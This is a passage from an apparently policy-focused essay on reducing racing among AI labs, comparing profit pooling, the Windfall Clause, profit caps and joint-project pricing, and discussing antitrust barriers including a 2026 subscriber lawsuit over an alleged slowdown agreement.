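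With pooling, the labs instead keep their separate models and share some of their profits. Suppose three labs each have an ordinary AI business worth $100 billion, and the first to finish a new model gains another $300 billion. (These are the proportions in Gan's baseline.) Before anyone knows who will win, the labs agree to put a share of all their profits into a pool and divide it equally.

| Share of profits pooled | First lab receives | Each other lab receives | Gain from finishing first |
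|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Half | $300 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| All | $200 billion | $200 billion | Nothing |

Suppose one lab could skip some safety tests. That would raise its chance of finishing first from about 33 to 43 percent, but add a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that left every lab with nothing. Without a pool, skipping the tests would raise the lab's expected payoff from $200 billion to $207 billion. With half the profits pooled, it would lower the expected payoff to $193.5 billion, so the lab would do better to run the tests. This is consistent with the lower hurdle that Gan's formula gives.

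However, pooling discourages honest improvements as much as it discourages shortcuts. A better training method that raised a lab's chance of winning by the same ten percentage points would be worth $30 billion to it without the pool and $15 billion with it. If the research cost $20 billion, a lab in the pool wouldn't do it. Where governments set the pace of frontier research, pooling is partly meant to reduce the effort labs put into it. But governments would presumably still want companies to work hard on making products reliable and easy to use.

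Pooling profits also weakens price competition. Suppose a lab takes a customer from a competitor and earns $10 of profit. Without a pool, it gains $10. If the labs pool half their profits, it gains only $5, because the other $5 goes into the pool, as it would have if the competitor had kept the customer. If they pool everything, no lab gains by undercutting another, and they would all do best by charging what a monopolist would. Bostrom's wide shareholding would avoid this problem because it spreads profits among the public without pooling them across labs, but each lab would still gain from beating the others.

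Pooling the licence fees would probably work better than pooling the sellers' profits. The sellers would all pay the project for the same model, compete for customers and keep their profits, so they would still have a reason to cut prices. The project would divide the fees among the contractors that developed the model, and because their shares would be fixed in advance, no contractor would get more by finishing first.

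### Would labs promise to give a windfall away?

*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits. It suggests that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become a substantial fraction of the world economy. The proposal is mainly meant to address unemployment and inequality, but the promise also reduces how much profit a winning company keeps.

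Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. They mostly use the version in which every lab knows how capable the others are. The leader then takes precautions s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second lab and e is enmity. If the winner must give away a share τ of the prize, enmity effectively falls to

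e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d is the fraction of a dollar's value that a lab loses by giving the dollar away. Take a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5. Without the clause, the leader takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If it must give away half the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls to about 0.31, precautions rise to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The leader also gains, because its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64. It keeps less of the prize but is much more likely to survive to collect it.

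Bova and colleagues find that labs have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. In their main example, two labs would each gain by pledging the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Founders who have already pledged most of their wealth might value it that highly, but ordinary shareholders probably don't. If the labs split the money equally instead, none would expect to lose money by signing before a leader emerged. In either case, the clause would take effect only if every competitor signed.

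The model leaves out the main drawback of pooling, which is that labs may work less hard if they share the prize. It can't capture this effect because each lab's capability is fixed in it.

The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch is also much weaker than the pledges in the model.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
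| Below 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion. Anthropic's total revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Even a company with profits of 2 percent of world output would give away only about a tenth of its profits. These rates would barely reduce a lab's incentive to hurry, so a joint project that wanted to use the clause to discourage racing would need payments to start at a much lower profit.

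The objections to the clause would be more serious if it applied at a low level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the worry that it would discourage innovation partly by pointing out that windfall profits are unlikely, so promising to give some of them up costs little today. That answer fails if the clause covers profits that labs expect to make. They also concede that investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. A joint project could avoid this problem by making the clause a condition of every licence, provided that no outside lab was selling a comparable product.

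Companies might try to evade the clause by moving profits to subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply it to the whole corporate group, which should stop the simplest attempts. A company like Google could still include the model in its search engine and earn the money from advertising. A fee for each use of the model would be easier to collect than a share of profits, but sellers would pass much of it on to customers.

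Capping profits is another version of the idea. OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. A cap removes the reward for winning only once profits reach it, and this one was so high that investors still had a strong incentive to race. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, so a joint project's limit would be safer in a treaty or statute than in a company's own rules.

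### Direct sale and the price of a monopoly

If the project sold access itself, as in MacAskill's plan, contractors would have no customers to race for. But the public would have only one seller, which may earn more by serving fewer people. Suppose each customer costs $1 to serve, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $1 and $9. Competing sellers would push the price down towards $1 and serve nearly everyone. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $5, and half the customers would go without.

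Free models would limit what the project could charge, because customers would pay extra only for whatever its model did better. The member governments could also order it to charge less. But they would give up some of their own revenue, and the United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would give up the most.

Sharing revenue among states also wouldn't do much for most people directly. Forethought's draft treaty reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally between countries and half by population. If the project made $100 billion in profit and nearly every country qualified, the population half would come to about 60 cents a person. Cheap API access is probably worth far more to these countries. A project meant to benefit people abroad should therefore focus more on its prices than on its dividends.

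### Could labs agree to share or slow down by themselves?

A private agreement to pool profits would probably break American antitrust law. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had kept separate newsrooms but set prices together and pooled their profits. Congress responded the next year with a law that allowed such arrangements when a newspaper was failing. AI labs would need a similar law to pool profits, or governments would have to impose the pool on them.

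Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement took place largely in public, when Amodei published his essay on September 12 and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed its proposals the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement rather than a shared opinion.

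The plaintiffs described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down alone. This is a problem for anyone worried about racing, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others. But the plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint would be much harder to make if governments had set the pace by law.

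Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this request "moat-digging," which implies that the companies want protection from competitors.

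Antitrust experts are wary of an exemption too. Most respondents in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected public safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

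Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure companies about a government challenge, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. A statute could, and it could be the same statute that set up the project.

Antitrust law does little to prevent one developer from winning the whole market, which is the outcome a joint project is meant to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, as long as it didn't get or keep its position by anticompetitive conduct. A lab that won the market by building the best model first might therefore break no rule. The law could also discourage cooperation, because three labs that agreed to share the market and slow down could be taken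 to court.

American legislation also wouldn't permit this cooperation under the other members' competition laws. The European Union, which includes Germany and the Netherlands, enforces its own, as do Japan and South Korea. A treaty could require each member to permit the same limited cooperation. It would need to specify what contractors may share, such as test results and reports of dangerous behaviour, and forbid them to discuss prices or plans for their own products. The project would have to enforce that ban every day, because researchers from competing labs would be working in the same buildings for years.
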